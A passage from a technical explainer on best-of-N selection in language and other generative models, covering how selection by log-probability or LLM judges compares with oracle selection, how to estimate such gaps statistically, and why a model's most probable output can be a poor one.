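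Speech recognition offers a case closer to log-probability. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, studied a speech model whose single best guess had a word error rate of 6.02%. The best of 16 candidate transcripts had an error rate of 4.44%, and the best of 128 had 3.53%. With 16 candidates, Novosad tried 11 ways of scoring transcripts from the speech model's own outputs and the audio, and none was significantly better than the single guess. A separate language model, which scored how plausible each transcript was as English, did help. With 128 candidates on new recordings, a method based on it cut the error rate from 5.96% to 5.42%.

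### How many prompts, how many candidates

Candidates for one prompt share its difficulty, so they are not independent evidence about how the selector will do on other prompts. Shah and Li therefore treat the prompt as the unit. Compute one value per prompt, take the average over T prompts, and use a 95% interval of

average ± 1.96 × s / √T,

where s is the standard deviation of the per-prompt values. If s is 0.4, the interval is ±14 percentage points for the 30 problems of one AIME competition and ±3.5 points for 500 prompts. Drawing a thousand candidates per problem would barely narrow the first interval, because most of that spread comes from differences between problems. To compare two selectors, apply the formula to their difference on each prompt, which removes much of the variation in difficulty.

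The recovered share is a ratio of averages, so this formula doesn't apply to it directly. The usual solution is a bootstrap, which draws T prompts from the test set with replacement, recomputes the share, repeats this many times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the GSM-Plus comparator with eight candidates, the interval on 1,319 problems was 72.7% to 80.7%.

When n equals M, the number of candidates per prompt, each prompt has only one subset, and the result depends entirely on the top-ranked candidate. In the worked example, the selector scores 0 at n = 8 because the candidate at rank 1 is wrong. If the candidates at ranks 1 and 2 changed places, it would score 1 at n = 8, while its score at n = 4 would rise only from 0.343 to 0.557. The estimate at n = M is still right on average, but it is much noisier than one for a small n from a large pool, so measuring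 best-of-64 with exactly 64 samples per prompt requires many prompts.

The formula can't be used for n above M. For coverage, setting p to the share of correct candidates in the pool and computing 1 − (1 − p)^n gives an underestimate on average. The expression is concave in p, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating p by the same amount raises it. A pool with no correct candidate is weak evidence that the model can't solve the prompt. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) found 20 prompts for which an image generator produced no correct picture in 128 attempts, although a version of it with further training did. With 1,024 attempts, the original generator solved half of them.

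### When the labels are noisy

So far the task reward has been fixed for each candidate, but human ratings of the same candidate can vary, and so can the outcome of an agent's action, which depends partly on what happens afterwards. Suppose an agent has 16 possible actions, and each leads to success half the time. If a tester tries each action once and the oracle picks the one with the best outcome, the oracle will almost always find a success, even though no action is better than any other.

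*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) reports this effect in models that control robots. Picking actions by a single observed outcome appeared to raise the success rate by 10.2 points. When the selector used three outcomes per action and a fresh outcome measured the result, the gain was 0.9 points. The true gain may be somewhat higher, because three outcomes only roughly indicate which action is best.

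This kind of noise inflates the oracle curve. If the selector is log-probability, the selector curve stays correct on average because log-probability doesn't use the labels, so the recovered share comes out too low. If the same noisy judge both selects and evaluates, the noise inflates the selector curve too. Shah and Li note that the winner's observed score can then rise with N even when all candidates are equally good.

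Their remedy is to score each candidate several times and keep the scores separate. With three scores per candidate, they choose a winner using scores 1 and 2 and evaluate it with score 3. They repeat this so that each score is used once for evaluation, then average the three results. This gives an unbiased estimate for a selector that uses two scores. For a selector that uses all three, they prove that no method can give an unbiased estimate in every case from those scores alone. One additional score for the winner is enough to provide one.

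### Why a pooled correlation misleads

A simpler check is to calculate the correlation between score and task reward across all candidates for all prompts. But this correlation depends both on how well the score ranks candidates for the same prompt and on how well it separates high-reward prompts from low-reward ones. Selection needs only the first ability, because it compares candidates for the same prompt.

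| Candidate | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10, wrong | −0.40, wrong |
| 2 | −0.12, right | −0.42, wrong |
| 3 | −0.14, right | −0.44, wrong |
| 4 | −0.16, right | −0.46, right |

Across all eight candidates, the correlation between log-probability and correctness is +0.40. This correlation reflects only the difference between the two prompts. The model is more confident on the easy prompt, and most answers to it are right. But the most probable answer is wrong on both prompts, so selecting the most probable answer scores 0, while random choice would score 0.5.

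*Poolwise* (2026) states that adding the same number to every score for one prompt leaves every choice within that prompt unchanged. Doing so can still change the pooled correlation a great deal. For example, subtracting 0.30 from the four scores on the easy prompt changes no choice, but turns the correlation from +0.40 to −0.67.

The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between scores and rewards after subtracting each prompt's average score and average reward. In the example, it is −0.77. Another method is to calculate a correlation for each prompt and average the results, as *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) does over pools of 64 candidates. This method has to leave out prompts whose candidates are all right or all wrong, because their correlation is undefined.

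Even a within-prompt correlation is only a partial check, since it measures the whole ranking, while selection depends on the top. In the earlier pool of eight candidates, log-probability has a correlation of +0.06 with correctness, yet selecting by it from four or more does worse than chance. The correlation can also change with pool size. Novosad measured the rank correlation between a transcript's score and its error rate, where a perfect score would give −1. This correlation weakened from −0.574 with four candidates to −0.270 with 128. Because a correlation from small pools is weak evidence about large ones, it should be measured on pools of the size the system will use.

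### A judge with good agreement and poor choices

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measures how much this matters when the judge is a language model. It used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses: two from one configuration of Llama-3.3-70B, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and the dataset's own quality scores served as the task reward.

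GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses. Landesberg says teams often assume that a judge with a correlation at that level is safe to use. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest recovered 21.0% of the possible gain (interval 18.9% to 23.3%). GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

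Differences between prompts in average score accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Both sets of scores tended to be low on the same prompts, which raised the pooled correlation but did not help in choosing among responses to the same prompt.

Landesberg also derives how the recovered share should depend on within-prompt correlation under ideal conditions. Suppose quality and score both follow a standard normal distribution, with correlation ρ. A candidate with score s then has an expected quality of ρs. The highest of n scores is on average as large as the highest of n qualities, so the top-scoring candidate's expected quality is ρ times that of the oracle's choice. The recovered share is therefore ρ, and a correlation of 0.27 should recover 27%.

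GPT-5 recovered less, and Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale that ran to 100, and 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt had equal scores. In a sample of 500 prompts, two or more responses tied for the top score 99% of the time. In choices between two responses, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly reduced the ties and raised the recovered share from 21.1% to 61.2%. Direct comparison doesn't always help, however. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% when it compared every pair among four responses, but 26.2% when it scored each response separately.

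The choice of test candidates can distort the result just as much. The dataset had a fifth response to each prompt, from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Including these responses raised the pooled correlation to 0.82 and the recovered share to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the four similar responses. A test pool should contain only the kind of candidates that the system will generate.

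In most best-of-N systems, all candidates come from one model with one prompt. Landesberg also tested this setup, on 24 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and a stronger model, GPT-5.2, provided the reference scores. The pooled correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and the recovered share was only 2.2%. With so few prompts, the 2.2% figure could easily be far off.

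Log-probability produces far fewer ties than a 20-value scale, but differences between prompts affect it just as much, as Zenn and Geiping's results showed.

### Ten thousand captions for one image

The clearest early example of the gap between likelihood and reward comes from image captioning. In *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2023) first trained a model to imitate human-written captions, then tuned it to increase a task reward called CIDEr. CIDEr measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with several human captions of the same image, and gives less weight to sequences that are common throughout the dataset. During this reward tuning, the model generates several captions for an image, and training makes a caption more probable if it scores better than the others.

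Pinto and colleagues took 1,024 images that neither round of training had used and sampled up to 10,000 captions per image from the model before and after tuning. For each N, they selected the caption with the highest reward and the caption with the highest likelihood under the model, then plotted the average reward for each selection method.

Tuning raised the share of captions with an expected reward above 125 from fewer than 5% to more than half. But with more than about 100 samples per image, the original model's highest-reward caption was better than the tuned model's. In that range, the original model's weakness was that no method available at the time of use could identify its best captions.

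As N grew, the most likely caption from the original model became significantly better than a single random sample, much as one would expect from greedy decoding. The improvement then stopped, and even with 10,000 samples, the most likely caption scored much worse than the tuned model's captions.

The size of the gap depends partly on the reward. The highest-reward caption is selected using the human captions of the image, and among 10,000 samples some will match their wording by chance. The tuned model had also trained on CIDEr, so some of its lead may reflect a better fit to that measure more than better captions. Neither point explains why selection by likelihood stopped improving so far below the best captions in the same pool.

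In 2026, Bhatnagar ran a similar comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, using a separate vision-language model as the selector instead of likelihood. On 398 prompts, a perfect selector needed about eight images from the original model to match one image from a reward-tuned version. The vision-language model still had not matched that image when choosing from 32, and with 16 it was 9.3 points behind.

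The average combined two different results. On the four fifths of prompts that didn't specify a position, choosing from 16 images was about as good as taking one image from the tuned model. On prompts that did, such as those asking for one object to the left of another, the pool often had no correct image to choose. People who looked through eight original images found a correct one for only 52% of these prompts, while a single image from the tuned model was correct for 92%.

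Bhatnagar's labels also show how much the measured gap depends on the judge. When people judged one set of 796 images, the selector's choice from 16 images scored 5.5 points below the tuned model. With an object detector similar to the one used in the tuning, the gap was almost twice as large, because the detector missed more of the original model's correct images. With a vision-language model similar to the selector, there was no gap, because that model marked more of the selector's mistakes as correct.

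## Why reward levels off while log-probability keeps rising

In the captioning experiment, the likelihood of the selected caption kept rising as the pool grew, while its reward stopped improving. Adding a candidate can never lower a pool's maximum likelihood, so the rise is not evidence of better captions. The leveling off of the reward needs a separate explanation.

### What a weak correlation is worth

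Landesberg's idealised case also shows how much reward to expect. Take all the answers a language model could give to one prompt, and suppose that their log-probability and reward are jointly normal with correlation r. Each then follows a bell curve, and the average reward changes in a straight line with log-probability. An answer whose log-probability is Z standard deviations above average has an expected reward of μ + rσZ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the reward for this prompt. The winner's expected reward is therefore

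μ + rσm_N,

where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. Statisticians call the winner's reward a concomitant of the top-ranked score, and *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) attributes the general formula to David and Galambos. Oracle selection ranks by the reward itself, so its expected reward is μ + σm_N.

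Suppose the answers to a prompt have an average reward of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the within-prompt correlation is 0.1.

| N | Winner's log-probability (standard deviations above average) | Winner's reward | Oracle's reward | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 51.0 | 60.3 | 9.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 51.8 | 67.7 | 15.9 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 52.3 | 73.4 | 21.1 |
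| 1,000 | 3.24 | 53.2 | 82.4 | 29.2 |

Choosing the answer with the highest log-probability from 64 candidates raises the expected reward by only 2.3 points over a single sample, although the best candidate is on average 23 points better than a random one. The difference between these two gains is the selection gap, (1 − r)σm_N, which widens as the pool grows. The selected answer's reward is also almost as unpredictable as a random answer's, since its standard deviation stays above 99% of the original 10.

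The expected maximum grows slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N), so the curves for log-probability and reward both flatten. In this model, the gain in reward is a constant multiple of the gain in log-probability. If the correlation is positive, reward therefore can't stop rising or fall while log-probability keeps rising. When the correlation is positive but small, reward can still appear to plateau in an experiment, because sampling noise can easily hide a gain of one or two points.

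### When the relation changes at the top

Real answers depart from this model in several ways. Many rewards have a ceiling. If answers are either right or wrong, oracle selection can't exceed 100%, so the gap stops widening once nearly every pool contains a right answer. Log-probabilities can also be skewed, because they can't exceed zero but may be very low for a few rambling answers. The maximum then rises more slowly than it would for a bell curve. The correlation may also come mostly from the rambling answers being bad, which doesn't help in choosing among the good ones.

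The most serious departure is a nonlinear relation between log-probability and reward. Let g(z) be the average reward of answers with log-probability z. For any g, the winner's expected reward is the average of g over the log-probabilities that winners have. As N grows, winners come from a narrower band at the top, and only the value of g in that band matters. Reward can drop sharply there even if it correlates positively with log-probability overall.

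Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a different explanation, which needs only noise. They treat a score as true quality plus random error with standard deviation σ. One correct candidate has a true quality Δ higher than each of the n − 1 incorrect ones. The best-scoring incorrect candidate is the luckiest of many, so its score is inflated by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), while the correct candidate gets no such bonus on average. The bonus equals the quality difference when the pool reaches

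n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

This limit is about 3 candidates if Δ equals σ, 8 if Δ is 2σ, and 91 if Δ is 3σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger pool.

The argument depends on the pool containing exactly one correct candidate, however large it gets. In best-of-N, the number of correct candidates grows in proportion to N, and noise raises the score of the luckiest of them too. If correct and incorrect candidates have the same amount of noise, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers at a score s grows as exp(Δs/σ²), so a higher score always means a better chance of being right, and a larger pool keeps helping. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that a single correct candidate is the hardest case and describe their limit as a lower bound on the safe size. Noise of this kind can explain small gains, but the reward falls as N grows only if some of the most probable answers are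 worse than slightly less probable ones.

### The limit at the mode

If the mode has probability q, a pool of N independent draws contains it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. When the pool contains the mode, the selector returns it because no other candidate can have a higher summed log-probability. As N grows, the winner's reward therefore levels off at the mode's reward, while the oracle's reward can keep rising.

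Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a prompt. Answer A has probability 0.40 and reward 0.4, B has probability 0.35 and reward 1, and C has probability 0.25 and reward 0. B is the best answer, but the selector returns it only when A is absent from the pool.

| N | Winner's log-probability | Winner's reward | Oracle's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.081 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| 2 | −0.985 | 0.554 | 0.722 |
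| 4 | −0.935 | 0.474 | 0.891 |
| 8 | −0.919 | 0.410 | 0.981 |
| 16 | −0.916 | 0.400 | 0.999 |

With two candidates, selection helps because it usually gets rid of C. With four, it already does worse than a random draw because it increasingly picks A over B.

The limit arrives sooner when the mode, the model's most probable answer, has a higher probability. If that probability is 0.2, ten draws contain the mode 89% of the time, and further candidates change almost nothing. If it is 0.001, even a thousand draws contain the mode only 63% of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature usually makes the most probable answers more frequent, so the selector reaches the limit with fewer draws. For a long mathematical solution, the mode may be so improbable that no practical pool will contain it. The selector then returns the most probable answer in the pool, and results about the exact mode apply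 only if answers near the top of the probability ranking resemble it.

As N grows, selection by mean log-probability instead approaches the answer with the highest average per token. This may be a long text that repeats one line, like the padded answer that had the highest mean in the earlier example.

### Sharpening and covariance

Best-of-N is one way to move from a model's ordinary answers towards its most probable ones. Another is to change the probabilities directly. Raise the probability of every complete answer to a power α and rescale the results so that they add up to one:

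p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α.

This is called sharpening. At α = 1 nothing changes, and as α grows the distribution concentrates on the mode. Low-temperature sampling is similar, but it rescales the probabilities one token at a time. Zenn and Geiping show that in general no single token temperature produces the same distribution over whole answers as sharpening.

They also give an exact rule for what sharpening does to any feature f of an answer, such as its length or its reward:

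d/dα E[f] = Cov(f, log p),

where both the average and the covariance are taken over p_α. The covariance is positive when answers with a high value of f tend to have a high log-probability. The rule follows from how each probability changes. A small increase in α multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends on its log-probability minus the current average, so answers above the average become more frequent and the rest become less frequent. If the more probable answers have higher rewards, the average reward rises.

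When f is log-probability itself, the covariance is a variance, which can't be negative. Average log-probability therefore never falls under sharpening, just as it never falls in best-of-N, but this is not guaranteed for the reward.

In the three-answer example, the covariance between reward and log-probability is +0.037 at α = 1, so sharpening helps at first. The average reward rises from 0.510 to 0.567 at α = 4. By α = 8 the covariance is −0.011 and the reward has fallen to 0.544. At α = 16 the reward is 0.463, and it approaches 0.4 as α increases further. The covariance changes sign because answer C, which was responsible for the positive covariance, has almost disappeared. Nearly all the probability is then on A and B, and the more probable of those two has the lower reward. A positive correlation among ordinary samples therefore doesn't guarantee that stronger selection will keep helping.

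*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) argues for sharpening on the central assumption that the answers a model is most certain of are also its best. On this view, models have hidden knowledge, and the difficulty is computational because high-probability answers are good but hard to find. The supporting evidence is the success of several earlier methods that train a model on its own outputs. Those successes suggest that the covariance is positive for some models and tasks over the range the methods covered, but they don't establish that it stays positive all the way to the mode.

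### What the most probable translation looked like

Researchers in machine translation came across this problem early because their systems searched for the most probable output instead of sampling. The usual method is beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial translations by one token at each step and keeps only the most probable results. The number it keeps is the beam size. A larger beam usually finds a more probable translation, so beam size has much the same role as N.

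Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam size for eight language pairs. Translation quality improved up to a beam size that ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian, then declined in almost all cases. Dividing each translation's score by its length raised peak quality for five of the eight pairs and usually moved the peak to a beam of 30 to 50, but quality still fell at wider beams. The decline occurred mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations.

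A failure like this can be a search error, where the program misses the most probable translation, or a model error, where the model gives a worse translation the higher probability. Beam search can't show how bad the model errors are, because it rarely finds the most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) therefore uses a search that always finds it. Adding a token can't raise a translation's log-probability, so once the program has a complete translation, it can abandon any partial one with a lower score. This removes enough possibilities to make an exact search feasible.

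The search covered 2,169 English sentences to be translated into German. The measure of quality was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. An empty translation consists only of the marker that ends the text, so its probability is a single factor. If the model gives that marker a probability of 0.0001 at the start, the empty translation is more probable than a good 30-token translation with an average (geometric mean) probability of 0.7 per token, which has a total probability of only about 0.00002. The most probable translation was empty most often for long sentences,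 including almost all of those over 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, it was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

Banning the empty translation did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable ones were only slightly longer than that minimum. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on the subset of sentences they could process, compared with 37.0 for beam search, so probability ranked translations of the right length fairly well. When they divided the log-probability by length, exact search scored 36.4 on the same subset, far above the 27.2 it scored without the adjustment but slightly below beam search.

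Stahlberg and Byrne saw this as a failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the decision to return the most probable translation. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models for six translation directions and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On held-out sentences from the training data, the samples covered 16% to 58% of the total probability on average. On test sentences for Nepali and Sinhala, where training data was scarce, they covered less than 1%. When probability is spread across so many translations, the most probable one hardly represents the model's usual output. Typical samples matched the lengths and word patterns of human translations better than beam search outputs did.

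Their samples also show how the mode can affect best-of-N. The empty translation appeared at least once in 1,000 samples for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the translation direction. It usually appeared only once, so a user who takes one sample would almost never see it. But if the empty translation is the mode, a selector that ranks those 1,000 samples by summed log-probability will return it. The pools also contained good translations. On METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, the best of 30 samples averaged 32.0, compared with 28.6 for beam search and 22.4 for one random sample.

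### The likelihood trap

In open-ended writing, the problem remains even when every text has the same length. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) gave the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model the first 20 words of a document and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. They selected 100 continuations with a wide range of log-probabilities, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

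The ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call the likelihood trap. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, a reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one at −14 finished the sentence and then copied the prompt word for word. For a different prompt, a string of near-random names and letters had a log-probability of −229. High log-probability thus screened out nonsense but favoured repetition. Dividing by length wouldn't change the ranking, because every text had 30 tokens.

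The continuations came from different prompts, so part of the curve may reflect differences between prompts. Best-of-N selection compares continuations of the same prompt, and the study didn't measure the curve for individual prompts. But its examples do show the reversal within one prompt, since the reasonable and repetitive continuations about the Falcons followed the same 20 words.

Texts beyond the turning point accounted for less than 0.5% of the model's samples. Taking 0.5% as the rate, the chance that a pool contains at least one is about 5% with 10 candidates, 39% with 100, and 99% with 1,000. The selector ranks any of these texts above every ordinary candidate, so log-probability can correlate positively with quality among typical samples and still produce bad selections from a large pool. A test with 10 candidates can therefore miss a failure that would affect most selections from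 1,000.

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by favouring probable texts but discarding any beyond the turning point. Their method still did poorly compared with ordinary sampling methods. Log-probability was not a good guide to quality even among the texts that remained.

### How far instruction-tuned models still show this

Training a model to follow instructions makes empty answers less probable. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used exact search to find the mode, or most probable response, for 1,000 instructions. They tested LLaMA-7B and two models made by training it further on instructions and responses, Alpaca and Guanaco. The mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with LLaMA-7B, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 instructions, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. But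 non-empty modes were often good responses. For the tuned models, most prompts with an empty mode were open-ended, with no single clear answer.

Dalal and colleagues tested newer models of about the same size on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used beam search over steps of reasoning. With a width of four, each of four partial solutions produces four possible next steps, and the program keeps the best four of the 16 results. They ranked partial solutions either by mean log-probability or with a scorer, a separate model trained to judge whether a step is correct. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly. The one-sample baseline is from the log-probability runs, and the baselines from the scorer runs differed from it by at most half a percentage point.

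| Model | One sample per step | Width 4, log-probability | Width 4, trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 51.2 |

The evidence that log-probability brought no gain is stronger than the evidence that it caused losses. The standard errors were 1.3 and 3.4 points for Llama's two results, and 1.6 and 2.7 for Mistral's, so each drop is less than twice its combined standard error. Beam search also applies the score at every step, so a poor score has more chances to lead to a worse answer than in best-of-N, which applies it once to finished answers.

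In one Mistral run on biology questions, the search often chose between paths with nearly equal scores. The top two scores were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of 2,770 selections, and at one step the search kept a path towards a wrong answer over one towards the right answer because its score was 0.009 higher. Dalal and colleagues also collected 25 questions where a single sample was right and the wide search was wrong, and found that the wrong paths had the higher scores. This is weak evidence against log-probability, because a search that maximises a score would also tend to end with higher scores on questions where it corrected a mistake.

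Zenn and Geiping's experiments apply more directly to best-of-N. They included pools of 8, 16 and 32 answers, along with seven other ways of generating answers, on Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Changing a method's settings almost always made the answers more probable, but accuracy rose in some combinations of model and benchmark and fell in about as many others. With current small models, then, more selection usually brings an unreliable gain, and the empty or endlessly repetitive outputs of older systems are an extreme case. None of these experiments used a leading commercial model.

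### Why a bad answer can be the most probable

A bad answer can have the highest log-probability for three reasons, each with a different remedy: the model was trained to imitate text rather than maximize reward, the good answer's probability is split among many wordings, or the model's probabilities for rare outputs are wrong.

Even a model that imitates its training data perfectly can have a bad output as its mode, the single most probable output. Yoshida and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence that has 20 equally good translations. Suppose a fraction ε of the training examples are instead split evenly among ten bad outputs, such as an empty text. Each good translation has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10, so a good translation is the mode as long as ε is below one third. If the task is instead to write the abstract of a scientific paper, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts,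 a bad output is the mode unless ε is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. So if one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model's mode will be a bad output, even though almost every abstract it samples will be good.

Translation experiments support this account. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), researchers added training examples in which the "translation" was just a copy of the source sentence. These examples harmed translations much more when the beam was wide than when it was narrow. An existing English–French system also produced more copies as the beam widened, from 2.6% of its outputs with a beam of 1 to 3.5% with a beam of 20.

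With a different kind of noise, the mode is better than a typical sample. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model trained on 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of a spelling mistake. Its samples contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. But each word is more likely to be right than wrong, so the most probable story has no mistakes. This helps explain why moderate selection by log-probability often works. Such selection removes scattered errors, which can take many forms, but favours errors that take the same form every time. If the repeated errors are easy to recognise, a program can filter them out before ranking. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable translations of a given length, up to 12 tokens, were nearly always fluent and relevant if that length was sufficient.

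Even if all the training data is good, log-probability can favor a wrong answer when the right answer's probability is split among many wordings. This is because log-probability ranks exact texts, while the user usually cares about what they mean. Suppose one random sample from a model is right 60% of the time, but the right answer has 30 wordings, each with a probability of 2%. One wrong answer has a single wording with a probability of 10%, and the remaining 30% goes to many rarer wrong answers. With 16 candidates, the common wrong answer is in the pool 81% of the time, and selection by log-probability picks it whenever it is there.

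*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) documented the same effect in multiple-choice questions. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" became the more probable answer. To remove the advantage of common wordings, they divided an answer's probability given the question by its probability given only a short phrase typical of the task. This raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier questions of ARC, another science test. The Coder-Reviewer score similarly penalises code that would be probable for any task.

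Splitting matters more when more probability goes to other wordings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a condition for multiple-choice questions. If the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the top option's lead over the next, other wordings can't have changed the choice. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, at most 0.2 is left for other wordings, which is less than the lead of 0.4. As the title indicates, giving the listed options more probability doesn't always help, so splitting can't be the only cause of wrong choices. The condition is of little use for long answers, because even a short proof has an enormous number of acceptable wordings. When the task has a final answer to compare, grouping candidates by that answer avoids much of this problem.

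Training causes errors in the tail of the model's distribution. Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.0001 when it should be zero. This raises the average training loss by only about 0.0001 per sentence, so training does little to correct it. The error is also harmless in ordinary sampling, but it may make the empty translation more probable than any real one. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentence got longer, but far more slowly than the probability of any single full translation.

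The model also misranks non-empty outputs. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) describes a sentence for which exact search listed the ten most probable translations. The empty one came first and the best one tenth, with several mediocre ones in between. A better candidate in the pool doesn't help if the model ranks it below worse ones. Neither filtering out empty outputs nor correcting for common wordings would put those ten in the right order.

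Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, argues that no existing explanation is complete. A model must respond to prompts it has never seen, which requires spreading probability over many possible continuations. Eikema concludes that a good mode is possible but that nobody should expect one.

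## When probable answers are correct and when they are only fluent

No theory predicts whether selecting by log-probability will yield good answers for a particular model and task, so developers have to rely on experiments. The most useful experiments measure how probability relates to correctness both across prompts and among answers to the same prompt.

### Four comparisons on the same models

Zenn and Geiping tested 14 open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with up to about 8 billion parameters. Half were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other half were post-trained models, trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. Each model answered up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 for mathematics, HumanEval for code, GPQA for hard science questions, MMLU for academic subjects, MedQA for medical exam questions, and IFEval, which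 checks whether an answer follows instructions about its form.

The answers came from eight methods. Low-temperature sampling, top-k, top-p and ε-sampling change the probabilities of the next token. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and ε-sampling drops tokens with probability below ε. Beam search and best-of-N look for the most probable complete answer. Scalable Power Sampling and Power-SMC draw from the sharpened distribution, which raises the probability of every complete answer to a power α.

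| What Zenn and Geiping varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| The prompt, with model and method fixed | More probable answers were usually correct more often |
| One method's settings, such as N | Answers became more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose |
| The method, each at its best setting | None reliably beat plain sampling at a temperature of 0.25 |
| The answer, with the prompt fixed | Correlations centred on zero, except on MATH500 |

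Even though the comparison used the correct answers to find each method's best setting, methods that found more probable answers than low-temperature sampling were often less accurate.

Log-probability tracks accuracy less closely for single answers than the correlations across prompts suggest. Zenn and Geiping sorted the answers by log-probability into ten equal groups and compared each group's average log-probability with its accuracy. For one 8-billion-parameter model on MATH500, the correlation was nearly perfect, but averaging removes most of the variation between individual answers, so the top group can still contain many confident errors. Rank correlations on individual answers had the same pattern but were less extreme. The benchmark and the type of model affected the correlations much more than the method did. Correlations were mostly positive for post-trained models but negative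 for base models on IFEval, where the base models' more probable answers tended to break the instructions.

### Why the link disappears within one prompt

A standard identity separates the two links. Let s be an answer's log-probability, let c be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and let s̄ and c̄ be their averages for one prompt. Then

Cov(s, c) = Cov(s̄, c̄) + average over prompts of Cov(s, c within the prompt).

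Cov(s̄, c̄) is positive if the model is more confident on prompts it usually gets right, as it tends to be on familiar questions. Hard questions also tend to need longer answers, which lowers the summed log-probability, but dividing by length hardly changed Zenn and Geiping's rank correlations, so length can't be the whole explanation. Candidate answers to the same prompt don't differ in familiarity or difficulty, so their log-probabilities vary with wording, length and solution path, which may have little to do with whether an answer is right.

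To measure how closely probability tracked correctness within a prompt, Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.25 and computed a rank correlation for each prompt. With 32 answers, chance alone gives these correlations a standard deviation of about 0.18, so their wide scatter around zero doesn't show that probability is strongly misleading on half the prompts. The average correlation is more informative because chance largely cancels over hundreds of prompts. It was near zero on every benchmark except MATH500.

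The correlation tended to be more positive on prompts where more of the 32 answers were correct, although the spread was large. A simple model suggests why. Suppose a share a of the answers to a prompt is right, and that right and wrong answers each come in the same number of equally probable wordings. The log-probability of a right answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by

ln(a / (1 − a)).

The difference in log-probability between the right and wrong answers is +2.2 if 90% of the answers are right, zero if half are, and −2.2 if only 10% are. In this model, log-probability is higher for whichever answer the language model usually gives. The positive and negative differences can cancel over a mixture of easy and hard prompts, but the average would be positive on a benchmark where the language model is mostly right.

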